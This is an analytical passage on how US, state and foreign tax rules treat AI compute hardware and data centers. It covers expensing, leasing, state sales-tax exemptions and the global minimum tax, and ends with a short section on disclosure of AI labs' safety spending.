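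To decide who gets the deduction, the IRS looks at who bears the risks and keeps the rewards of ownership, even if the parties call the contract a lease. If a lab rents chips for five years and can then buy them for a dollar, it has in effect bought them on credit.

Frontier labs already rent computing on a large scale. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which has plenty of profit to set the write-offs against. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total includes about $121 billion for Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

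If cloud companies compete hard and can get enough chips, their tax savings should lead them to charge the labs less. If chips are scarce, the labs will still pay the old price and the cloud companies can keep the savings.

A lab could gain only a little from expensing, which cuts the income that servers must bring in by at most 3.2%, as an earlier section showed. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have saved no more than about $330 million even if its suppliers had passed on their full tax savings. The true limit is lower because part of that spending went to electricity, buildings and staff.

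Anthropic's filing suggests that other things affect rents much more. The company attributes its third-quarter loss primarily to two items, one of which is $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The tax treatment of the servers doesn't depend on the length of a cloud contract, so the price gap must come from scarcity and what suppliers charge for flexibility. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available.

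Some companies that rent computing to AI labs also lose money. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to the investment site inter.capital, and Stoculator's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that SpaceX lost $4.28 billion in a single quarter. A hardware owner that is losing money may have no immediate tax saving to pass on to the lab.

### Landlords that borrow

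The negative tax rates described earlier for debt-financed equipment apply only if the owner has enough profit to use both the write-off and the interest deduction. A company set up only to own one data center doesn't have that much profit.

Suppose such a landlord borrows $10 billion at 8%, buys servers, and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments. It collects $2.7 billion a year in rent after running costs, and the servers are worthless after five years. Its total profit after interest is $977 million.

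If the landlord expenses the servers, it has an $8.1 billion tax loss in the first year. The 80% limit applies every year after that, and the landlord pays a total of $381 million in tax. It also ends up with $838 million of unused losses, which it can use only against other income. If it instead depreciates the servers on the ordinary schedule, its deductions fall closer in time to its rental income, and it pays only $205 million. This landlord should therefore decline bonus depreciation, as companies are allowed to do.

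A different legal structure can make the immediate write-off useful again. If the landlord is a partnership, its losses pass to the partners, so a partner with large profits elsewhere can use them at once. A bank can also own the servers and rent them to the landlord. In either case, the profitable partner or bank will want a share of the tax saving. Groz describes JPMorgan Chase, one of the six companies on Gardner's list, as deeply involved in financing data centers.

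### Do the rules favor incumbents?

The rules favor companies that are already profitable. An established company can use a new deduction in full immediately, while a newcomer without profits has to carry its losses forward without interest, and can then use them to offset only 80% of its taxable income each year. Pecoraro and colleagues found the same pattern for research in the tax returns they studied.

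The government doesn't pay out 21% of every loss in cash because it would then also be funding businesses with no prospect of profit, and people would have a reason to invent losses. Paying interest on carried-forward losses and removing the 80% limit would fix most of the delay problem without paying companies that never become profitable.

The tax rules put the leading labs at a disadvantage, but this is unlikely to decide who wins. On the assumptions above, the delay cost OpenAI roughly 4% of its 2025 spending, and a lab that rents servers recovers some of what it would lose by owning them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, so waiting for a deduction won't stop it from hiring researchers or training a model. A hyperscaler's larger advantage is its profit, which can pay for a data center whatever the tax rules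 are.

The disadvantage is more serious for a small AI company that needs its own hardware and can't easily raise money. Notice 2026-7 slightly widened the gap between large and small companies, since only those large enough to owe the minimum tax could benefit from it.

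## Do hardware write-offs speed up the AI build-out?

The hardware write-off probably makes the AI build-out slightly larger. Most estimates of how companies respond to such tax breaks imply that the write-off explains 4% to 11% of the spending increase that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. One influential study allows for a much larger share, but it mostly covers companies very unlike these four.

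### More, sooner, or no different

A company that gets a write-off may buy servers it would otherwise never have bought, buy the same servers earlier than planned, or do what it would have done anyway and keep the tax saving as a windfall. Economists call the part of subsidized spending that would not have happened without the subsidy "additionality."

Even an effective write-off mostly subsidizes purchases that companies would have made anyway. Suppose companies would have bought $100 billion of servers without it, and the 2.6% saving leads them to buy $103 billion. The government gives up about $2.7 billion in revenue and companies buy an extra $3 billion of servers, but they would have bought 97% of the subsidized servers without the write-off. Critics can therefore be right that most of the benefit is a windfall even if defenders are right that the policy increases investment.

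### Bonus depreciation in the 2000s

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) used the tax returns of about 128,000 US companies from 1993 to 2010. Congress introduced bonus depreciation twice in that period, both times in a weak economy, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the tax break with the effect of the weak economy.

The two economists compared industries instead. An immediate write-off is worth more on equipment with a long tax life, so a telephone company that buys cable gains more than an office that buys computers. They found that industries with long-lived equipment increased investment more than the others only in the years when the tax break applied. They estimate that the tax break raised investment in qualifying equipment by 10.4% from 2001 to 2004 and by 16.9% from 2008 to 2010. If the industries that gained least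 did not respond at all, the increases come to only 3.9% and 6.0% of total investment.

Investment in buildings, which did not qualify for the tax break, showed no clear change. The economists also repeated their analysis as if Congress had introduced the break in each of five earlier recessions. They found an increase only in the one that began in 1973, around the time that Congress brought back an investment credit.

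Small companies responded about twice as strongly as large ones. When the present value of the deductions on a dollar of equipment rose by one cent, investment rose by 6.3% among the smallest 30% of companies and 3.2% among the largest 30%. Companies with little cash responded 2.6 times as strongly as those with plenty. Companies without taxable profit showed no detectable response, even though they could carry the deductions forward.

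Companies thus seem to care much more about this year's tax bill than about the present value of the saving. In the study's example of $1 million spent on computers, a 50% bonus was worth only $20,000 in present value but cut the first year's tax by $140,000.

Hyperscalers do have taxable profit, which is one reason to expect some response from them. In other ways the study is a poor guide to AI. Its median company had $26 million in sales and bought $370,000 of qualifying equipment a year. Computer manufacturers and technical service firms were among the industries that gained least from bonus depreciation, so they served mainly as the comparison group. The study is mostly about whether companies buy more machinery and telephone lines when these get cheaper, so applying it to AI requires assuming that companies respond similarly to cheaper servers.

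Comparing industries also can't measure price changes across the whole economy. If every company bids for the same equipment, higher prices may offset some of the extra investment.

### Buying the same equipment sooner

A temporary tax break gives companies a reason to buy equipment sooner. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, explain why the effect should be strongest for long-lived equipment. A pipeline that will last for decades is worth almost the same to its owner whether it arrives this year or next, so the owner will readily move the purchase to get a tax saving. A company has less reason to buy a server a year early, because part of the server's short life would pass before the company needs it.

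House and Shapiro used quarterly data on 36 types of equipment and buildings to compare actual purchases with a forecast of what companies would have bought without the 2002 and 2003 tax breaks. Investment rose sharply in the types that gained most, which had tax lives of 15 or 20 years. At a 5% interest rate, 50% bonus depreciation cut the cost of 20-year property by nearly 5%, but the cost of computers by only about 1.3%.

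Their results don't transfer easily to AI hardware. They warn that their method can be "quite misleading" for lasting policies or for equipment that loses value quickly. The current write-off is permanent, and servers lose value quickly. A hyperscaler has no deadline, though it might still hurry if it expected a later Congress to repeal expensing. The temporary write-off for factories requires construction to begin before 2029, so it could bring forward some chip factories.

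Most of the increase in investment that Zwick and Mahon measured in the 2000s seems to have been additional, at least over a few years. If companies had only moved their purchases forward, investment should have slumped afterward. Zwick and Mahon found that it was slightly lower two years later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Weaker and broader estimates

Cohen and Cummins (2006) concluded that bonus depreciation was ineffective. According to House and Shapiro, Cohen and Cummins compared how investment changed in two groups of equipment, one with tax lives of five years or less and one with tax lives of seven years or more. House and Shapiro object that most of the equipment in the two groups had a life of either five or seven years, and neither kind gains much from bonus depreciation. The comparison also treated the policy as starting in 2003, although companies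 may have started responding in late 2001.

These are fair reasons to doubt that bonus depreciation failed in general. But servers are five-year property, so if the gain for such equipment is too small to detect clearly, the gain for AI servers may be too.

*Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017) used changes in depreciation rules, investment credits and tax rates to study purchases of 30 types of equipment over a much longer period, from 1959 to 2009. A subsidy worth 1% of the price raised equipment purchases by about 2% but US production by only about 1%, because foreign factories made roughly half of the additional equipment. A US tax break can therefore speed up the construction of American data centers while much of the extra manufacturing happens abroad.

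*Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that, after the 2017 tax law, companies with the average tax change raised domestic investment by 20% compared with companies whose taxes did not change. The Tax Foundation notes that the study used 12,000 corporate tax returns and followed companies for two years after the law. The 20% reflects the whole package, including the cut in the corporate rate, so we can't credit it all to expensing. In the paper's model, the long-run effect on the whole economy is smaller, at 7% more domestic capital, and the resulting growth recovers only about a twentieth of the lost revenue.

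Forecasts for the 2025 law are modest. Brosy reports the Tax Policy Center's estimate that expensing for equipment and research, together with the looser limit on interest deductions, will raise investment in 2035 by 1.5%. It expects the whole law to raise investment by only 1%, because more government borrowing will leave less money for private investment. The center expects the three business provisions to raise gross domestic product by 0.3%. The Tax Foundation expects a long-run increase of 0.7% from expensing equipment and research alone. Both forecasts cover the whole economy, not AI in particular.

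### How much of a $330 billion increase?

The four hyperscalers spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, as reported by Fortune in October, total as much as $740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $145 billion at Meta. That would be $330 billion, or 80%, more than in 2025.

A saving of 2.6% on the price of a server cuts the income it must bring in by 3.2%, as an earlier section showed. Economists commonly estimate that investment rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% fall in that required income, according to Brosy, and the Congressional Budget Office uses 0.7%. At 0.7%, a cut of 3.2% raises investment by about 2.2%, so the write-off would account for $16 billion of the planned $740 billion.

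Zwick and Mahon's results are harder to place because they measured the response in two ways. With the method used in older studies, the response of their largest companies is within the usual range, a 0.5% to 1% rise in investment for each 1% fall in the after-tax price. Their main model gives a much stronger response of 7.2% for the average company, and the same calculation gives about 4.4% for the largest 5% of companies.

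The table applies each estimate to the four companies' plans, under the generous assumptions that all of the $740 billion qualifies and that the whole response occurs in 2026.

| Estimate used | Extra investment | Amount in 2026 | Share of the $330 billion increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the usual range (0.5%) | 1.6% | $12 billion | 4% |
| Congressional Budget Office (0.7%) | 2.2% | $16 billion | 5% |
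| High end of the usual range (1%) | 3.2% | $23 billion | 7% |
| House and colleagues | 5.2% | $37 billion | 11% |
| Zwick and Mahon, largest companies, main model | 14% | $91 billion | 28% |
| Zwick and Mahon, average company, main model | 23% | $139 billion | 42% |

Brosy reads Zwick and Mahon as implying a response of 1.5% to 2%, which would explain 10% to 13% of the increase. The estimate in the last row is the least relevant to hyperscalers because it gives a company that buys a few hundred thousand dollars of equipment as much weight as a very large one.

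Every row probably overstates the effect of the 2025 law. Buildings and land don't qualify, nor does equipment used mainly abroad. Without the law, companies could still have expensed 20% of the price in 2026. Full expensing also already applied to most equipment bought in 2025, so some of the response should be in that year's $410 billion, not in the increase after it.

Rivalry could make the effect larger. If the tax break leads one company to build another data center, its competitors may build more to keep up. Estimates from ordinary industries would miss part of this extra construction.

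Even by the highest estimate, the write-off accounts for less than half of the increase. To isolate its effect on AI, economists would need to find similar spending that did not get the write-off, which is difficult because all the profitable hyperscalers got it at the same time. They could, for example, compare a company's server spending in the United States with its server spending abroad.

### What companies had planned before July 2025

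The four companies had announced most of their 2025 spending before Congress passed the law. In January and February 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend about $100 billion, Microsoft $80 billion in its financial year ending in June, Alphabet $75 billion, and Meta $60–65 billion. That comes to more than $300 billion, about three quarters of what they spent in 2025.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a large effect. Companies could already guess in early 2025 that the new Congress would restore expensing, and the final law covered equipment acquired from January 20. Zwick and Mahon likewise think companies began responding to the 2002 law before it passed. The dates are also weak evidence about 2026, because the companies announced most of that year's increase after the law was in force.

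The rise in spending in 2024 is harder to explain with taxes. The first-year write-off had fallen from 100% in 2022 to 60%, and companies had to spread their research deductions over five years. The four companies still spent well over $200 billion that year, far more than in 2023. Demand for AI was strong enough to outweigh the less favorable tax rules.

### When suppliers cannot make more

A tax break can increase the amount of equipment companies buy only if manufacturers can make more of it. In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that a 10% investment credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so sellers received between a third and two thirds of the benefit. The increase lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports. In an earlier version (1997), he also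 found this for equipment for which many of the buyers could use the subsidy.

If supply is completely fixed, the seller can capture the whole benefit of expensing. Suppose AI chips cost $30,000 each, the makers can't produce any more this year, and the last buyer finds a chip barely worth the price. Under the ordinary depreciation schedule, the chip costs that buyer about $24,500 after tax savings. With expensing, the buyer could pay about $31,000 for the same after-tax cost. If all buyers can use the write-off, they bid the price up to about $31,000. They get the same number of chips as before, and the chip maker keeps the extra $1,000 per chip.

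Other economists have challenged Goolsbee's estimate. Whelan (1999) argued in *Tax Incentives, Material Inputs, and the Supply Curve for Capital Equipment* that tax breaks happened to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs, and found no link between tax breaks and prices after accounting for those changes. House and colleagues reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data, but it shrank when they used revised figures and more years. House and Shapiro also found no clear price increase after the 2002 and 2003 tax breaks.

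So tax breaks probably don't raise the price of ordinary equipment by much. AI hardware is less ordinary, and it fits Goolsbee's conditions well when orders exceed what the factories can make. The main bottlenecks work differently, though:

- Chips: Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and relies mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC, to make them. Imports normally hold prices down because foreign factories can fill extra US orders, but they can't do that if the whole world is already buying from the same factories. Nvidia and TSMC can then keep much of the benefit.
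- Memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. They can shift production away from memory for phones and laptops, so AI companies can get more of it, partly at the expense of people who buy phones and laptops.
- Packaging: This step joins chips and memory into one unit. TSMC also dominates the most advanced form of it, but can usually add packaging lines faster than anyone can build a chip factory. A shortage should therefore raise prices for a shorter time.
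- Grid connections: Utilities generally can't auction connections to the highest bidder, so companies wait in line, and the tax break doesn't shorten the wait. The benefit can go to people who own sites that already have power, or to the makers of generators and transformers.

A power shortage also makes the write-off less valuable. Because a company can't deduct servers until they are ready for use, a one-year wait for electricity delays the whole tax saving. At an 8% discount rate, that delay costs the company about 1.6% of the servers' price, more than half of what it gains from expensing.

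Even when supply is fixed, the tax break can affect who builds. Foreign companies generally don't get the US deduction, and AI labs without profits can't use it right away. If these buyers compete for the same chips as profitable American companies, the price may rise by less than the full tax saving, so the profitable companies can outbid them. The hyperscalers among those companies then build faster, even though the world produces no more AI hardware.

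In House and Shapiro's model, the effect of a subsidy on investment depends heavily on supply. For equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, a permanent subsidy that cuts the cost by 3.2% would raise investment by about 2.5% if suppliers produce 1% more for each 1% rise in price. If suppliers can't produce more at any price, investment doesn't rise. Supply should limit investment less over several years, because high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. The write-off may therefore do little for the build-out in 2026 and somewhat more by the end of the decade.

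### Would they have spent the money anyway?

Matthew Gardner told Faler that the idea that companies are building AI because of the tax laws "doesn't pass the laugh test." He argues that they are racing to build because they expect AI to be very profitable. Groz adds that the six companies with the largest tax breaks, which include all four hyperscalers, held nearly half a trillion dollars in cash.

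The expected profits are a strong reason to think that most of the spending would have happened without the write-offs, but the write-offs could still affect the few projects that are barely worth building. A hyperscaler could have a hundred data centers that it would build under any tax system and three more that it would build only if they became slightly cheaper.

The Tax Foundation bases its defense of expensing on such marginal projects. It modeled 15 hypothetical investments, from a supermarket to a steel mill, and calculated that the 2025 law raised their average annual return by 0.88 percentage points. The data center discussed earlier gained slightly less. AI companies can't predict their revenue or the useful life of their chips with nearly that much precision, so the write-off probably determines whether only a few projects get built.

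Another defense of expensing is that it only postpones tax, as Michel argues in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?* But that also makes the benefit small, so it shouldn't change investment much unless companies need the cash now.

Some hardware write-offs do speed up the build-out. *The Expense Cycle* (2026), from the S Corporation Association, a lobby group for privately owned businesses, argues that expensing lets a company short of cash buy equipment it otherwise couldn't afford. Zwick and Mahon's results support this for small companies with taxable profit, but many of the AI companies most in need of money have no taxable profit.

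Full expensing gives the hyperscalers a lot of cash. If they spent 65% of their planned $740 billion on servers in the United States (the share in the Tax Foundation's example), it would cut their 2026 tax by about $65 billion more than a 20% write-off would have. But they already used some deductions in 2025 that they would otherwise have taken in 2026, which reduces the net gain to about $54 billion, or 7% of their planned spending. They could probably have borrowed that much. Still, many companies with plenty of cash cut their capital spending when the 2022 research rule raised their tax bills, so the extra cash may have some effect on investment by even the richest companies.

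## How do state and foreign tax rules affect where AI is built?

State sales taxes give companies a reason to choose one state over another, unlike the federal write-off, which is the same in every state. Most states exempt the servers in large data centers from sales tax, which saves the buyer about twice as much as federal expensing. These exemptions probably have a strong effect on which state gets a data center and a much weaker one on how much AI hardware companies buy in total.

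### A tax on every generation of servers

If a state charges 6% sales tax on $10 billion of servers, the buyer owes $600 million. The buyer can deduct that tax as part of the servers' cost, which cuts its federal tax by $126 million. A sales tax exemption is therefore worth $474 million after tax, or 1.8 times the $260 million the buyer gains from expensing the same servers.

The company saves again each time it replaces its hardware. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), says data centers usually replace their computers every five years. If the company bought three generations of hardware on that schedule at $10 billion each, the exemption would be worth about $1 billion in present value at an 8% discount rate.

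Few other differences between states affect the cost of AI servers as much as sales tax. Suppose $10 billion of servers draw 250 megawatts around the clock. A 6% sales tax on them would cost $600 million. Electricity that costs one cent less per kilowatt-hour would save about $110 million over five years, so the tax costs as much as paying over five cents more per kilowatt-hour for those five years.

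Virginia exempts a data center company and its tenants from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators until 2035 if the company invests at least $150 million and creates 50 well-paid jobs. Virginia extends the exemption to 2040 for companies that invest at least $35 billion, and to 2050 for those that invest at least $100 billion, if they also create enough jobs. Amazon has an extension.

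### What the states give up

By JLARC's count, the number of states with a sales-tax exemption for data centers rose from 28 in 2019 to 34 in 2024. A few others have no sales tax. Counts from 2026 range from 36 to about 40, partly because they include other incentives, such as property-tax relief.

Virginia's sales and use tax exemption for data centers saved companies $929 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $1.94 billion in 2025, on $33.2 billion of equipment. The 2025 figures come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which uses company-reported data that the department did not check.

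The cost in Texas rose even faster. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the state's data center tax exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022 and will cost at least $1.3 billion this year. In 2023, the state comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $180 million over the 2027–2028 budget period. In 2025, the forecast for the same period was more than $3 billion. Ohio expected to lose $136 million but lost $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

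States wrote these exemptions when data centers were smaller, and generally put no limit on the total cost. They also don't always know whether companies meet the conditions. By July 2026, Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 qualified data centers and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Did Virginia's exemption cause the investment?

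Virginia's tax department says that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The department took that figure from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which gives it only as an upper limit ("up to 90 percent").

To estimate how much investment the exemption caused, JLARC calculated that the tax savings equaled 21% of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then applied a general scale that converts the size of an incentive into the share of investment it caused. JLARC did not observe what companies did without the exemption, and the scale does not account for other reasons a company might choose Virginia, such as its fiber-optic network and closeness to federal agencies. Data center companies told JLARC in interviews that the exemption was important, but they had an interest in keeping it.

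Some evidence suggests that tax exemptions have a large effect on where data centers are built. The only major US data center markets without an exemption or its equivalent are in California and northern New Jersey, and JLARC notes that both are small relative to the number of customers nearby. But electricity and land are also expensive in California, so taxes may not be the main reason there.

The 90% figure decides whether the exemption pays for itself. The tax department estimates that investments from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 will bring the state and its localities $5.35 billion in tax over five years, compared with $3.23 billion lost to the exemption. Without the exemption, any company that came anyway would have paid the sales tax on top of its other taxes. Using the department's own numbers, the result for other assumptions is:

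| Share of investment the exemption caused | Net effect on state and local revenue |
|---|---|
| 90% | +$1.25 billion |
| 75% | About zero |
| 50% | −$2.2 billion |
| 25% | −$4.3 billion |

The exemption thus loses money if it caused less than about three quarters of the investment, and a rough scale can't rule that out.

Virginia's counties do much better financially than its state government. About two thirds of the $5.35 billion is local revenue, mostly from property taxes, while the state bears most of the exemption's cost. JLARC estimates that the state government gets back only 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up.

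### Is the exemption a subsidy?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls data centers one of the most subsidized industries in the United States. Its *Economic Development* says that the few states that have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents per dollar of sales-tax exemption. The low end matches JLARC's estimate that the state gets back 48 cents per dollar, which leaves out what counties collect. Every Texan (2026), an advocacy group, says that tax breaks may help a new industry get started but that data centers in Texas are already booming.

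The libertarian Cato Institute takes the opposite view. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that generally available exemptions for business purchases make the tax system more neutral. A sales tax is supposed to fall on consumers. If a state taxes a server and then the service it provides, the customer pays tax on a price that already includes tax. The tax also rewards companies for making their own equipment, because doing so can avoid one layer of tax.

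Most other rich countries avoid this problem with a value-added tax (VAT), which lets a business reclaim the tax on its purchases. A British company normally gets back all the VAT it pays on servers, and this is not usually called a data center subsidy. JLARC also accepts that exempting computers fits the usual principle of not taxing what a business uses in production.

Cato's argument supports exempting every company's servers, but most states don't do that. In Virginia, a small firm that buys one server for its own office pays sales tax, while a company that invests $150 million in a data center doesn't. The argument is also weaker where the state never taxes the final service. Virginia generally doesn't tax software that customers use over the internet, and it can't tax sales to customers in other states, so much of what its data centers produce is never subject to its sales tax. Because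 the exemption removes a bad tax only for large data centers, it favors them over other businesses.

### States that have pulled back

Several states tightened their data center tax exemptions in 2025 and 2026, mostly because of their cost and public anger over electricity prices. Most often, they stopped accepting new projects. Arizona will take no applications from July 2026 to June 2029, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Illinois and Ohio also paused their programs for new projects, and Massachusetts delayed opening one, according to Leddy's *States diverge on data center tax incentives*. These pauses may help companies that already have an exemption, since new projects nearby have to pay the full tax.

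Washington State ended its tax exemption for replacement servers on July 1, 2026. The governor's office expected this to raise $60 million a year, Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. The governor now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers, which would raise about $25 million more.

There is a good argument for taxing replacement hardware first. Once a company has paid for a building and a power connection, it is unlikely to abandon them over a 6% tax, so exempting later hardware gains the state little. Most of the local economic benefit also comes from construction. The law firm Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) describes the same option for other states. But companies compare sites on their costs over 15 to 20 years, according to JLARC. If they expect a state to tax their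 second generation of servers, they will be less willing to build there.

Other states have raised taxes on the electricity data centers use. Minnesota ended its exemption for that electricity in 2025, and EY (2026) reports that North Carolina has done the same. Virginia kept its exemption for servers but approved the country's first statewide tax on data center electricity (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

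Texas could make the largest change. Governor Greg Abbott has promised to work with the legislature to repeal the state's sales-tax exemption in 2027. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

### Opportunity zones

Opportunity zones are low-income areas where investors get federal tax benefits. The 2025 tax law made the program permanent, and new zones take effect on January 1, 2027, with larger benefits in rural areas.

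An investor who sells an asset at a profit and puts the gain into a fund that invests in a zone can postpone the tax on that gain for five years, and then pays tax on only 90% of it, or 70% for a rural fund. After ten years, any increase in the value of the new investment is also tax-free. A corporation with a $100 million gain would ordinarily owe $21 million now. If it uses a rural fund, it owes $14.7 million in five years, which has a present value of $10 million. This saves it 11% of the money invested, before counting any tax-free growth.

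Jason Smith, chair of the House tax-writing committee, said the change would make the case for rural data centers "far more compelling." SEJ's *Rural Data Centers Are in for a Big Federal Tax Break* (2026), which excerpts a WIRED article, reports that experts expect mixed results for rural communities and that some hyperscalers don't seem eager to use the program.

Hyperscalers' lack of interest makes sense because the benefit requires a capital gain, and they pay for data centers mainly from operating profits and borrowing. Tax-free growth is also worth little on servers, which lose value quickly. It is worth more to an outside investor who owns the land, the building or a power plant.

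The benefit probably won't create many jobs in poor areas. According to JLARC, a typical large data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Virginia tried something similar in 2020, when it cut the requirements for its exemption in distressed areas to 10 jobs and $75 million in investment, but very few data centers have qualified. Many of those areas lacked high-voltage power lines or large flat sites. Rural areas have a better chance of attracting data centers for AI training, which don't need to be close to customers.

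### Five foreign approaches

Other countries use different combinations of write-offs, research relief and tax holidays:

| Country | Servers | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Full deduction in the first year | 20% taxable credit, including rented computing and data |
| Canada | Temporary full deduction for computers in use before 2027 | 15% credit, or 35% for smaller Canadian-controlled private companies |
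| China | Full deduction for items up to 5 million yuan, through 2027 | Extra deduction equal to 100% of research costs |
| India | Tax holiday for foreign cloud companies until 2047 | No general extra credit |
| Ireland | Deduction over eight years | 35% refundable credit |

Expensing is worth more in Britain than in the United States because Britain's tax rate is higher, at 25%, and its ordinary deduction schedule is slower. Under that schedule, a company would deduct 40% of the price in the first year and then 14% of the remaining balance each year. At an 8% discount rate, full expensing is worth 5.5% of the price, or about 3.7% if the ordinary schedule would let the company deduct the remaining balance when it scraps the servers after five years. Equipment that a company buys to lease to others doesn't qualify for full expensing and gets only the 40% deduction.

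Britain's tax relief for research has covered cloud computing and data licenses since 2023. A profitable lab that spends £100 million on rented computing for research gets a £20 million credit, pays tax on it, and keeps £15 million. The US research credit would be worth about £6 million on the same spending. A lab without profits can receive cash, but the government generally limits the payment to £20,000 plus three times the lab's payroll taxes. A lab with few employees and large computing bills could easily reach that limit.

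The British limits on overseas research apply to contractors and agency workers, not to cloud services. A lab in London can therefore claim relief while renting servers in Norway. The rules give it a reason to keep its researchers in Britain but not to put its hardware there.

Canada, China and Ireland are more generous to a company that owns its research servers than the United States, where the normal credit for an owned server is zero. Canada has restored its credit for equipment used almost entirely for research. China counts the yearly depreciation on such equipment toward its extra deduction, which saves a company 25% of the cost at the standard tax rate, or 15% if the company qualifies for the lower high-tech rate. Ireland gives its credit on part of a server's cost, in proportion to how much the server is used for research.

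Renting space in an Indian data center could expose a foreign cloud company to Indian tax on part of its worldwide profit. India's tax holiday, announced in February 2026, removes that risk for sales to customers outside India, but the company must serve Indian customers through a local reseller. The data center still pays tax. If it belongs to the same group as the cloud company, India will accept a taxable profit of 15% of its costs. On $100 million of costs, the tax is about $4 million, however much the cloud company earns from the servers.

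### The 15% global minimum tax

Many countries now apply a minimum tax of 15% to multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million. A group calculates its tax rate separately for each country and owes a top-up tax wherever the rate is below 15%. The top-up can cancel the benefit of a tax break. For a tax credit, the result depends on whether the government would pay the credit in cash.

A refundable credit counts as extra income if the company can receive all of it within four years. A non-refundable credit counts as a reduction in tax, which pulls the rate down much further. Suppose a subsidiary makes $100 million in a country with a 15% tax and earns a $10 million research credit:

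| | Refundable credit | Non-refundable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax counted | $15 million | $5 million |
| Profit counted | $110 million | $100 million |
| Tax rate under the rules | 13.6% | 5% |
| Top-up tax | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| Value of the credit after top-up tax | $8.5 million | $0 |

Governments therefore have a reason to offer cash. Ireland pays its credit in three yearly installments, which meets the four-year rule. Expensing also keeps its benefit under the minimum tax, because the rules generally treat postponed tax on equipment as already paid. China's extra deduction would not, because it reduces tax permanently without a cash payment.

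The example leaves out an allowance that exempts some profit based on a company's payroll and equipment, which helps data center owners because they have so much hardware. In January 2026, countries also agreed to protect some non-refundable incentives tied to spending or production, usually up to 5.5% of the company's payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is larger. For $10 billion of servers depreciated over five years, that protects up to $110 million of tax breaks a year.

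The same agreement exempts American corporate groups from top-up taxes that foreign governments would have charged on their US profits. Those taxes therefore don't reduce the benefit of Meta's research credits, but a subsidiary in Dublin still owes Ireland's own top-up tax.

### More AI, or the same AI somewhere else?

The strongest evidence in this section is about where data centers are built. Even if Virginia's exemption caused 90% of the investment there, most of those data centers could have gone to Ohio or Texas instead. Companies told JLARC that without the exemption they would build only what was "absolutely necessary" in Virginia and would likely move other development elsewhere.

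Research credits seem to work similarly. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), the economist Daniel Wilson found that companies did more research in a state that introduced a credit, but that nearly all of the increase was drawn away from other states.

Each state has a reason to keep its exemption as long as its neighbors do, even if they would all collect more by ending theirs together. If every state charged 6% on servers, those servers would have to bring in 6% more income. Based on the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of how companies respond, investment in servers would fall by about 4%. That is larger than the roughly 2% effect of federal expensing, but much smaller than the 80% increase that the hyperscalers planned for 2026. The 4% figure assumes that companies would not move the servers abroad, a possibility that a later section considers.

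Where data centers are built can still affect how much is built when electricity is scarce. A tax break may let a data center open years earlier if it draws the project to a place with spare power, or delay it if the local grid is crowded. JLARC expects demand for power in Virginia to double within ten years if nothing limits its growth, and says that utilities may have to make new data centers wait.

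## How much is spent on AI safety, and does tax law count it as research?

The leading AI labs don't routinely publish audited figures for their safety spending. The most useful number is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. Much safety work probably qualifies for the US research credit if a company does it in the United States before releasing the model. Monitoring a released model and studying its social effects mostly don't qualify, and nonprofit evaluators can't use the credit.

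### What the labs disclose

Company accounts normally give research spending as a single total, so investors can't tell how much of it went to safety. System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, describe safety tests and their results but usually omit the cost of the tests.

Independent indexes depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, sends labs a questionnaire for its safety index and publishes their answers. It asks labs to leave out confidential information, and a lab could decide that this includes its budget.

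Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't commit the company to a particular amount of safety spending, and the company pays income tax under the same rules as other corporations.

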